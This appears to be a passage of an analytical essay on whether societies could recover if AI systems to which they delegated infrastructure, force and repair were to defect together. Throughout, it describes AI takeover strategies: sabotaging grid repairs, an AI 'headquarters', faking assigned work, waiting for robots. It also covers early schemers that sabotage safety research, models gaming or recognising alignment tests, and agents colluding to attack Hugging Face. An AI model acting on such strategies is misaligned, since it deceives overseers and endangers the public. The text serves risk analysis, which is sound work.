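In 1983, many operators of automated plants had once run the same process by hand. Bainbridge warned that later generations would lack those skills and that classroom teaching would not supply them, since people learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in. She suggested some hands-on control in every shift, or practice on simulators, although simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults. Companies that automate to save money have a financial reason to skip this training.

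A fallback also needs people, equipment and records. The US nuclear weapons programme lost nearly all of these for Fogbank, the code name of a secret material it made in the 1980s for one of its warheads. When it needed more in the 2000s, the old plant had closed, almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left, and few records remained. Engineers spent years recreating the process, and the result still had faults. They then found that the material depended on an impurity in the original ingredients, which modern methods removed. The original workers had apparently never known this, so even complete records of their work would not have mentioned it.

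Some fallbacks disappear because companies remove old equipment. British telephone companies plan to close the old landline network by the end of January 2027. Its phones draw power from the telephone exchange, so they work during a blackout. The digital lines replacing it fail when the home loses power, unless the customer has a battery. Records can also survive in a form that only software can use. If a warehouse's robots put goods wherever there is space, even a complete list of its contents doesn't help staff who can't open the database.

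Finally, the volume of work may grow beyond what people could handle manually. In 1968 the New York Stock Exchange closed on Wednesdays for months because clerks could not keep up with the paperwork for about 13 million shares a day. US markets now trade more than ten billion shares a day, so a workforce of clerks as large as the one in 1968 could restore only a tiny fraction of the trading.

### How quickly people lose skills

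The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help them spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they worked with AI on some days and without it on others. In the first three months of this arrangement, they found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The rate with AI was 25.3%, which was also lower than before its introduction.

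The study had no control group, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the drop. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the four centres performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. The drop was steepest at the two centres with the highest starting rates, and those rates might have fallen anyway. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, arguably the ones that matter most, hardly changed. Budzyń and colleagues still found the effect after adjusting for patients' age and sex. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against attributing the drop to AI alone.

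A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of examinations before they used AI and in 30.0% after they stopped. These results could hide a loss, because some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and they had gained well over a year of extra practice by then.

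Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss may be temporary. If so, doctors who suddenly lost their AI would do worse in the first days of an outage but recover with practice during a long one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians only in the Polish study.

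Airlines have used automation for much longer. Werfelman (2015) describes a NASA-led study in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Even pilots who said they rarely practised could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, but the pilots had become worse at mental tasks such as tracking their position without a map display. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 pilots on a landing approach flown by hand and did find worse control, mainly among long-haul pilots, who make few landings. Recent practice predicted the 126 pilots' performance better than total experience did.

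Many airlines discourage or forbid hand-flying with passengers on board, according to a survey of just over 20 airlines described in Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025). Some pilots also avoid practising because they fear that flight-monitoring software will pick up a small deviation, and the least experienced pilots practise least.

In programming, AI may stop people from acquiring the skill at all. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 mostly junior software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz minutes later, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the gap was largest in debugging, the skill engineers would need most if they could no longer trust the AI's code. Engineers who left the coding or debugging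 to the assistant averaged below 40%, while those who used it to understand the code averaged 65% or more. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who scored higher may already have been better learners.

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with ChatGPT scored 89% on the coding tasks, compared with 69% for those without it. But right after the session, only 48% of the ChatGPT group could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85% of the others. Working developers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that with AI they spent much less time stepping through code to find faults and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. They reported finding and fixing about as many bugs as before.

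Some evidence suggests that using AI can improve people's later work without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites a study in which call-centre staff who had used an AI assistant worked faster during its outages than they had before they got it. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, senior lawyers who had used AI did better than a control group on a later task without it, though junior lawyers did no better on average. In Yao's own data on 10,419 competitive programmers, those whose practice looked AI-assisted improved slightly less, except among programmers who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Yao could not observe AI use directly and inferred it from patterns such as solving more problems at the first attempt.

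On this evidence, experts do not quickly forget their jobs, and Bainbridge's worry about the next generation has better support than the worry about experts forgetting. The manual fallback may therefore depend mainly on how long people who learned to work without AI remain in the workforce. If 5% of them leave each year (an invented figure), about 60% remain after ten years and 36% after twenty.

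### Three recoveries

On 23 December 2015, hackers took over the control computers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and switched off about 30 substations, cutting power to around 225,000 customers. The hackers, whom Ukraine and the United States linked to Russia, also wiped computers and ruined the devices that connected control rooms to substations, so operators could not switch the power back on remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, restoring power to everyone within about six hours. The companies had to keep running parts of the network by hand for months.

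Ukraine's crews restored power because the switches still had hand controls and the staff still knew how to use them. The hackers also could not interfere once somebody was standing at the switch. A more modern grid with fewer field staff might have taken longer to recover.

The Danish shipping company Maersk was luckier. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program and destroyed data on computers around the world. Maersk lost nearly all of its roughly 150 domain controllers, the servers that record who may use which machine. Each held a copy of the others' data, so the company needed only one intact controller to restore the rest. It had one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the malware arrived. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, and nobody in that office had a British visa, so an employee flew to Nigeria and handed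 a drive containing the data to a colleague, who carried it to England.

Maersk then reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in about ten days. Its chairman said the company moved about 80% of its usual volume by hand in the meantime. Ships kept sailing, cranes still worked, and staff could take bookings through personal email and WhatsApp. Maersk therefore needed both the surviving server and workers who understood shipping.

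On 28 April 2025, voltage on the Spanish grid rose too high and power stations began disconnecting to avoid damage, which raised the voltage further. Within seconds, mainland Spain and Portugal had no electricity. Restarting a grid is hard because most power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can start.

A *black start* restarts a grid without outside power. It begins at a station that can start by itself, often a hydroelectric dam, which needs little more than a battery or small diesel generator to open its gates. Operators use its output to start a larger station nearby and then connect customers a block at a time. They have to keep supply and demand closely matched, or the frequency drifts and the stations shut down again. Crews build several of these small working grids, called islands, then match the timing of their alternating currents and join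 them.

Spain started its hydroelectric plants but could also draw power from France and Morocco within about half an hour. Portugal connects only to Spain and had to restart its grid on its own. Its two black-start stations, which can start without power from the grid, failed several times and succeeded only about four and five hours after the collapse. Portugal had its grid back around midnight and Spain by about 4 a.m., less than 16 hours after the blackout began.

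All three recoveries started from something the failure had not reached: a hand-operated switch, a disconnected server or a neighbour's grid. If AI systems defected across a whole continent, France might have no power to supply to Spain. The defecting systems would also have reason to look first for anything the failure had missed.

### When recovery comes too late

People can recover from a breakdown without lasting harm only if, for every essential service,

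restoration time < buffer time

Restoration time has to include any wait for other services, which is easy to overlook when each company plans for its own failure.

Suppose a country loses electricity, telecommunications and water on the same day. With the other two services working, crews could restore electricity in one day, telecommunications in half a day and water in a day and a half. People can cope for five days without electricity or telecommunications and for four days without water. These figures are invented. If only one service failed, crews would restore it well before people could no longer cope without it.

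But telecommunications need electricity, and the water system needs electricity to run its pumps and telecommunications to control them. Repairing electricity, telecommunications, and water in that order takes 1 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 3 days, which is still soon enough. However, power crews need telecommunications to coordinate their work. If their repairs take three times as long without phones, electricity returns after three days, telecommunications after three and a half, and water after five, which is a day too late.

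| Service | Buffer time (days) | Restored alone | All three fail, crews have radios | All three fail, no radios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Telecommunications | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Water | 4 | 1.5 | 3 | **5** |

Battery-powered radios would solve this, because the power crews could then communicate without the telecommunications network, which itself needs electricity. Even if work at the waterworks went twice as fast, restoring water would still take 4.25 days.

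Buffers also depend on other services. The four days without water might rely on tanker deliveries, but tankers need fuel, and filling stations need electricity to pump it. If the tankers stopped on the second day, the buffer would shrink, and even the crews with radios might be too late.

Sabotage can delay restoration far more than poor coordination does. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note in *Superintelligence Strategy* that large grid transformers can take years to replace. Engineers could ration electricity and route it around a few burnt-out transformers, but if AI systems running the grid destroyed many of them, households would run out of supplies before replacements arrived.

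### Slow repairs and permanent losses

A country can miss the deadline and still recover eventually, but many people can die before it does. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, the power company took about eleven months to reconnect the last customers. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that there were nearly 3,000 excess deaths in about the first five months.

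Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist on this distinction. They count three outcomes as permanent: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never rebuild, and a lasting loss of human influence over the future. Showing that a disaster would be long and terrible does not establish any of them. Someone who predicts a permanent outcome also has to explain why the survivors could never reorganise. In their notation, slightly simplified, the risk is

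P(permanent) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent without catastrophe)

where Q is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes after a catastrophe. With an invented 10% chance of catastrophe and Q at 95%, the first term is only 0.5%. The second term covers cases like Christiano's ignored order, where people lose control while the lights stay on, so a good record of rebuilding after disasters reveals little about it.

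Mass death could make a loss permanent if too few people survived to keep complex industries going, though the survivors might still rebuild over centuries. Lost knowledge alone seems less likely to cause permanent loss. Engineers recreated Fogbank, but they had working laboratories, a large budget and the rest of modern chemistry. People who had also lost those would need far longer.

"Superintelligence Strategy", a paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, argues that dependence on AI could become irreversible. Companies that rely on AI would outpace those that don't, and the faster economy would then need more AI to manage it. Eventually, people would lose the skills to take charge again and would be unable to remove AI from essential infrastructure and markets without risking collapse. The paper compares this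 to dependence on the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm.

The comparison supports a weaker claim than irreversibility. Nobody would choose to shut off the Iberian grid, but when it failed, engineers restored it within a day. A government may likewise consider giving up AI too damaging to do by choice, yet manage without it when forced to. Hendrycks and colleagues are more convincing about armed forces, since a country that gave up military AI while its rivals kept theirs would be exposed to them. But countries could still solve that problem by acting together, even if none can solve it alone.

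History suggests that societies can rebuild after severe damage. American bombing destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 Japanese cities during the Second World War. The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein found in 2002 that the typical city regained its former place in the ranking of cities by size within about 15 years, though Hiroshima took about 30. Most of the people who knew how to build and run the buildings and machines that were lost were still alive, and much of the technology of the time was simple enough to repair without the factories that had made it. A society that had relied on AI for a generation might have intact buildings but far fewer people who knew how its machines worked.

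Japan's cities also had the advantage that the bombing stopped. Suppose defecting AI systems have disabled 100 substations, and crews can restore 20 a day. If the defectors disable d more each day, the repair takes

100 / (20 − d) days

Repairs would take five days if the defectors do nothing further and 20 days if they disable 15 a day. If they can disable 20 a day, the crews never finish, however skilled they are. The soldiers and police of the human enforcement backstop would then have to stop the defectors before the crews could repair the grid.

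## How much delegation would make defection decisive

Defection would be decisive if people could not regain control afterward, and no single percentage of delegation marks that point. To regain control, people would need armed force, essential services, reliable information and the ability to repair what breaks, and they may have delegated each of these to a different degree. A country whose soldiers were all human might still be unable to find out which power stations AI systems had seized, or to get them running again.

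### A simple model

If people have delegated a share d of some function to AI systems, and a share c of those systems defects, the share of the function that remains is

1 − dc

If AI systems do a share d of a function's work, and systems that defect do a share c of that delegated work, then 1 − dc of the function remains after the defection. The function fails if this falls below s, the minimum that people need. All the values in this model are invented, including an s of 0.5. With d at 0.6 and c at 0.5, 0.70 of the function remains, which is enough. The function fails when d is 0.9 and c is 0.8, because only 0.28 remains. In practice d and c would probably rise together, because more delegation makes a takeover more likely to succeed, which pushes more systems past their cutoff for defecting.

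The function fails when c is greater than (1 − s)/d. At d = 0.9, it fails if about 56% of the systems defect, and at d = 0.6, if about 83% do. If people have delegated half the work or less, the function survives even if every system defects.

A government may not know which systems have defected. If it switches off all of them to be safe, output falls as far as if all had defected. At d = 0.6, output falls to 0.40, so a function that would have survived the defection fails because of the response to it. People who have delegated more than 1 − s can't switch everything off for longer than their buffer time without the function failing.

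The table applies the model to four functions, with 80% of the AI systems defecting in each.

| Function | Delegated (d) | Minimum needed (s) | Share remaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.84 | Survives |
| Essential services | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | Survives |
| Information | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 | Survives |
| Repair | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.44 | Fails |

On average, people have delegated half the work and keep 0.60 of it, which is more than any of the four functions needs. But repair fails, and the other three would probably fail too as their equipment broke down, unless people could rebuild their repair crews in time.

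The model treats every system as equally important. Suppose ten AI systems run a port, and half the port's output depends on the one that schedules the cranes, while the other half depends equally on the other nine. The port loses half its output if the crane scheduler defects alone, but only about 22% if four of the others defect.

The model also leaves out what each side does next. If people take over a share h of the lost work, and the defectors disable a share i of whatever still functions, the share that remains is

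(1 − dc(1 − h)) × (1 − i)

People could then rescue the function that had fallen to 0.28 by taking over about 31% of the lost work, and defectors could bring down the one that had stayed at 0.70 by disabling about 29% of what was left. Human replacement usually starts near zero and grows as people relearn the job, so a function may fail at first and recover later.

### Why the threshold could be abrupt

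In this model, each additional defection does the same amount of harm. But when services depend on each other, the harm can stay modest up to some point and then become total. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) showed how this can happen with two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station needs one computer, which gets its electricity from that station.

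The cascade starts when some stations fail at random, which also stops their computers. The losses break each network into clusters, and the model assumes that only the largest cluster in each still works. Because the two networks are connected differently, some of the computers that are now cut off belong to stations that were still running. Those stations stop too, which cuts off more computers, and this repeats until nothing more fails.

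If the connections are random, with k per station or computer on average, and a share p survives the initial failure, the share P still working at the end satisfies

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

The term in brackets is the chance of having at least one connection to the working cluster. It is squared because a station needs that connection in its own network and its computer needs one in the other. For a single network, the formula is the same without the square. With k = 4, the two formulas give these results:

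| Initial failures | Single network still working | Interdependent networks still working |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |

Someone who watched the interdependent networks lose 20% and then 30% of their stations would have little reason to expect total failure at 39%.

The result relies on the strong assumptions that the first failures are random, that each station depends on exactly one computer and each computer on exactly one station, and that nothing outside the largest cluster works. Real grids can keep small islands running, which makes them sturdier than the result implies. But defectors could choose which stations to disable, which would make a real grid more fragile than random failures suggest.

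The collapse is less abrupt when the networks depend on each other only partly. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) modeled two networks in which some members could work without the other network. In one version, every member of the first network depended on the second. The collapse was abrupt if more than about 21% of the second network's members depended on the first, and gradual below that.

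In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali (2014) doubted that such models describe real grids, where failures spread according to the physics of electricity. In three models that included the physics, connecting the grid more closely to its communications network usually made it less vulnerable, presumably because operators could respond better. The exception was an extreme case in which a communications failure immediately caused a grid failure.

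The effect of a defection may depend on what each machine does when its AI controller stops sending commands. A power station that holds its last safe setting gives people time to respond, while one that shuts down brings the grid closer to failure. A controller that has defected might instead send harmful commands.

### What defectors would need afterwards

AI systems that had taken control would have a buffer time of their own. A data centre's backup generators usually hold fuel for only a day or two. Chips last for years but fail steadily. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them from hardware faults. At an illustrative failure rate of 9% a year, about 62% of a data centre's chips would still work after five years without replacements. Making new chips would be difficult because the most advanced ones come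 mainly from a few plants in Taiwan, which depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on thousands of specialists.

The systems would also need somewhere safe from shutdown. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky accepts that people could attack or switch off the few places that hold most of the servers once they realised what was happening. He calls the safe place an "AI headquarters", meaning property the systems control where they can run servers and factories, do research and build weapons. Human allies could rent the property so that it would officially belong to people. The systems might also use a company's own servers and fake the results of their assigned work, or make a deal with a government. Karnofsky thinks a headquarters could become dangerous enough that people would hesitate to attack it, as they would with many small countries.

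The obvious objection is that AI systems without capable robots still depend on people for nearly all physical work, such as delivering fuel, replacing chips and repairing cooling pumps. If defecting systems let the population starve, they would soon lose their own electricity.

In 2026, AI systems' dependence on human labour is one of the best reasons to doubt that their defection could be decisive. A takeover that killed most people seems self-defeating, but one that kept them working is harder to rule out. Occupying armies have often run countries with the labour of people who hated them. AI systems could pay workers, deceive them about who employed them, or threaten to cut off their water. Those workers would have leverage because the systems could not replace them quickly, and a strike by data-centre technicians might do them more damage than an army could.

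An AI system that understood this would have reason to wait for robots before defecting. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, misaligned AI cooperates with people until a robot economy can run without them, then kills them.

Low delegation also carries a danger, according to Karnofsky. If people ran only a few AI systems, plenty of computing power would be available for rent, and a single escaped system could use it to make many copies of itself with little competition. Keeping d low protects the functions that people would otherwise hand over to AI, but it does not prevent that kind of escape.

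### Where delegation stands in late 2026

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about AI every two weeks. In its latest figures, 25.0% of establishments use AI and 28.2% expect to use it within six months (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The share using AI had been between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*). Among firms with at least 250 employees, it averaged 40.7% by early October.

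That last figure comes from Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, who also explains that comparisons over time are difficult because the Bureau has changed its question. Until November 2025 it asked only about using AI to produce goods or services, then about using AI in any business function. Since 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, it has asked about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI.

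Workers report more use than firms do. Gallup found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% use it daily (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). A two-year study by Gallup and two partners put weekly use at 28% (Chalfant, 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*).

These adoption rates provide very little evidence of how much control AI has. A bakery that writes its advertisements with a chatbot would count the same as a power company that handed its control room to AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, 66% of the firms using AI used it only to help people with their tasks. Most had AI in three business functions or fewer, and sales and marketing was the most common. Estimating d requires knowing how much of a function would stop without AI, which these surveys don't measure.

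Figures on what AI agents may do without approval are a closer measure of delegation. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey in which 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, but only 49% could audit everything the agents did. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* describes a poll of 1,754 business and government leaders, 41% of whom said agents could make or approve material business decisions. Only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery for most or all of their agents.

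Both surveys suggest much more delegation than the Bank of England found in UK finance, where 2% of firms gave agents broad autonomy. Part of the gap probably comes from differences in wording, because even an agent that files an email without asking has acted without sign-off.

Companies sometimes take authority back from AI agents. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that in July, 75% of firms using autonomous agents either let them make some changes to live systems after only automated checks or planned to within a year. In August, the share was 56%. A drop that large in one month may partly reflect differences in who answered the survey.

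Even where people must approve each action, they may have little control. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, about 86% approved a plainly dangerous command that researchers had slipped in. Users do seem to read the agent's proposed plans, since they reject 39% of them. In August, Anthropic began replacing individual approvals with an automated check by default, including for its own staff. Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish figures that make human approval look useless, but a 97% approval rate is hard to reconcile with careful review.

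Delegation has gone furthest in software. Nearly half of the actions that agents take through Anthropic's models are software engineering, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October 2025 that Claude was writing about 90% of the code on many of the company's teams. AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers and does a growing share of their research. People there still choose which models to train and release, so the share of code overstates how much of each company they have handed over. But it shows how much work they would have to take back if they stopped trusting the models.

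### How fast delegation might spread

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and the slow process of changing how organisations work. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take about as long, with safety-critical uses the slowest, and more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. They also warn that wide adoption does not mean heavy use. By August 2024, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted at most 3.5% of working hours.

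More recent evidence supports their view of the average firm. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. AI was in use at 69% of their firms, yet executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

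People who expect rapid delegation can point to other figures. Lichtenberg notes that firms' use of AI is 2.3 percentage points higher than they had predicted six months earlier. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that show activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. The Decoder reports that the company also believes models could already handle more autonomy than users give them, a gap called "deployment overhang". If that is right, delegation could jump without any new model, just because managers changed their settings. AI may also speed up its own adoption by doing the tedious work of connecting itself to old software, which the electric motor could not do.

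Each view could be right about different jobs. Hospitals and power grids may change slowly while software operations and monitoring, which ranked near the top for leverage, change within a year or two. An economy could then have a low average d but a very high d in the roles that matter most.

Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for expecting people to stay in control also doesn't apply well to correlated defection. They argue that companies have little use for AI they can't control, because it performs poorly and causes expensive accidents. This should lead companies to reject systems that fail often, but they would have no such reason to remove a misaligned system that did its job well until the day it defected.

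In a later guide to their essay, the two explained that by "normal" they did not mean unimportant or predictable. They also wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with several of the people behind the faster scenario. The two groups still disagreed about the pace of change but agreed that AI alignment is unsolved and that AI systems must not control critical systems.

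### What to measure

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control of their water supply through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining control of it. They can also lose control of a service while keeping control at a higher level, such as over whether to replace the company that runs it. To stay in control of a service, people need to sense what is happening, decide what to do, act on the decision and have enough capacity to cope when something gets in the way, each of which can be tested.

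| Measurement | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Output after an hour, a day and a week with all AI switched off | Whether people can keep the function above s |
| Share of planted dangerous requests that human reviewers reject | Whether human approval means anything |
| Largest share of the function that runs on one developer's models | How large c could be if those models share a flaw |
| Number of staff who ran the function by hand in the past year | How quickly people could take over lost work |
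| Share of data-centre and power-plant repairs that robots finish alone | How long defectors could manage without people |

The timed test is the most informative, if it's realistic. A company should switch off its backup AI and any AI its suppliers use for the service, and rely on whoever is on shift that day rather than veterans who have had a month to prepare. A water company might find that it could supply 90% of its customers after an hour, because the tanks were full, but only 40% after three days. With s at 0.5, a one-hour test would have missed the problem.

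A company that switches off its AI alone as a test can still call a contractor or buy from a competitor, so its result will be too optimistic about a failure across the whole industry. Testing every company at once would be more accurate but could hurt people, so regulators would probably have to start with one district or a simulation. None of these tests measures interference by defecting AI, because the AI is switched off.

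Publishing the results would also be risky. Results showing that people could cope would discourage defection, but bad results would reveal to every misaligned system that an attempt was likely to succeed.

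## Early and partial defections as a warning

Misaligned AI systems that all waited for the right moment would give people no warning, but some would probably misjudge it. If a few systems defected and failed, people could learn of the danger while they were still able to respond.

### Why a system might defect too early

A misaligned system may overestimate its chances. Suppose again that systems join a takeover only if they think it has at least a 25% chance of success, but the true chance is 5%. Most systems may estimate the chance roughly correctly and keep working, while a few badly overestimate it, act, and fail.

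Some systems may have goals that they can't advance by waiting. A system whose only goal is a high score on today's task gains nothing from a takeover next year, so it will cheat now if it finds a way.

A system may also expect its developer to retrain or replace it soon. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (Julian Stastny and colleagues, 2025) discusses this case for "early schemers", which are misaligned AI systems that act strategically but have at most about a 1% chance of ever gaining much control over the future. Such a system could hope that its successor will take over and share its aims, but a new round of training may produce quite different aims. It could try to shape its successor's training, but it would have to do so in secret, and its developers failed to instill the aims they intended even when working openly. A successor might also reward it for its help,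 although the two could not agree on terms beforehand.

Such a system has little to lose, but it would not necessarily rebel. In a fictional example by Stastny and colleagues, a misaligned model finds security holes in its data centre but decides that exploiting them isn't worth the risk of being caught. It does its job, quietly sabotages some safety research, and never attempts a takeover. Nine months later, the company deploys a more capable misaligned model, which eventually leads to a takeover. The company never learns that the earlier model was misaligned, so it has no reason to be more careful with the later one.

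### Paying an AI system to reveal itself

Stastny and colleagues propose offering early schemers something better than a tiny chance of power. An AI company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the model's interests. In return, the model would demonstrate its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety work, and disclose security holes and any signals its copies use to collude. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the model had kept its side of the deal.

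Suppose a takeover is worth V to the model and has a chance p of success, while the deal is worth D and the model thinks people will honour it with probability c. If we ignore what the model would lose in a failed takeover, it should prefer the deal when

cD > pV

If p is 1% and c is 20% (an invented figure), D must exceed 5% of V. If p is 30%, D must exceed 150% of V, which people could not offer even if they gave the model everything. Deals of this kind therefore suit weak systems, and people have less to gain from proposing them as they delegate more.

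Raising c is the hard part. A model could not sue over a broken deal, and it could reasonably suspect that the offer was a test, because developers often test models in invented situations. It would also have to reveal its secret first, and by default it would not remember the negotiation. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends avoiding some of these problems by starting with deals that people can complete soon and the model can verify.

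A model with nothing to hide might also accept the money, or say it was misaligned because the question seemed to invite that answer. Stastny and colleagues would probably pay only models that really were scheming and could help. A demonstration, such as reasoning in a way the company's monitors miss, would be better evidence than a confession.

### How correlation affects the chance of a warning

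Suppose that each of 500 AI systems has a 1% chance of defecting early in a given year. If they are independent, the chance of at least one early defection is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99%

If 500 AI systems each had an independent 1% chance of defecting early, on average five would defect and the other 495 would still be working. If all 500 instead shared one disposition and one trigger, there would be a 1% chance that they all defected at once, and people would then get their first warning on the same day as the full-scale event.

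The beta-factor model covers the cases in between, with β again as the share of each system's 1% that comes from a common cause.

| β | Chance that at least one system defects early |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 50% | 92% |
| 90% | 40% |
| 99% | 6% |
| 100% | 1% |

Warnings become unlikely only if the shared cause makes up most of the risk, which is fairly encouraging. But the table assumes that the rest of the risk is independent for each of the 500 systems. If the systems are copies of five unrelated models, and all copies of a model act alike, there are only five independent chances of a warning, so the probability of getting one falls to about 5%.

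Isolated defections may also reveal little about the shared cause. With β at 50%, two or three systems would defect each year for unrelated reasons. Engineers might fix each one correctly and still know nothing about the flaw all 500 share.

People also have to notice a defection for it to serve as a warning. If systems defect independently, noticing only one defection in ten lowers the chance of seeing any from 99% to 39%.

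Similarity between copies does help people, because a developer that catches one copy defecting, or persuades one to reveal itself, learns something about all the others.

### Why warnings might not come

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano wrote that society might not respond seriously until it had a clear warning shot, but that people who were good at stopping small failures might never see a medium-sized one. For example, suppose a bank blocks every unauthorised transfer that its AI agents attempt. Those blocked transfers would not make a government reconsider the use of AI in banking, and the first transfer that the bank fails to block could be enormous.

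His other reason, from the 2023 talk, is that the response to a failure can hide the problem. If an AI system wrecks the server it runs on, its developers will probably train it not to do that. It may learn to behave well, or that small misbehaviour fails and only an attempt people cannot undo is worth making. Christiano did not know which it would learn. He imagined AI systems taking over North Korea and warned against using even that as a training example of what not to do, because other systems might conclude that they had "got to think really, truly big".

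This could look like progress. Suppose that developers produce 1,000 models, of which 800 are aligned, 150 misbehave at the first opportunity and 50 wait for a better one. If the developers find and discard 90% of the impulsive models, incidents fall by 90%. But the patient models' share of the misaligned ones rises from 25% (50 of 200) to 77% (50 of 65).

Researchers cannot easily tell whether this is happening. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that companies report how their models do on alignment tests, but training may just have taught the models to game those tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

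### The case that small incidents are enough

Christiano thought that people would probably get clear experimental evidence in advance if the danger was real. Researchers can set up a situation in which a model would benefit from misbehaving and see what it does, without waiting for an accident. He also expected some failures outside the laboratory. A wrecked server is a less obvious sign of a possible takeover than a captured country, but he hoped that milder evidence would be enough of a warning.

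There is already a good deal of evidence of early and partial defections. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, contains 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its authority and was deceptive in some way. Anyone who takes these cases seriously can see the problem without waiting for a disaster.

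People might not act on the evidence. Christiano said he would love it if people gave up on language models the first time one threatened to murder a user's family, but he did not think the world was on track to do that.

### The Hugging Face break-in

A much larger warning came in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents at once to test how well they could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but some found they could leave messages for each other in a software store they all used. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records on behalf of METR and Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

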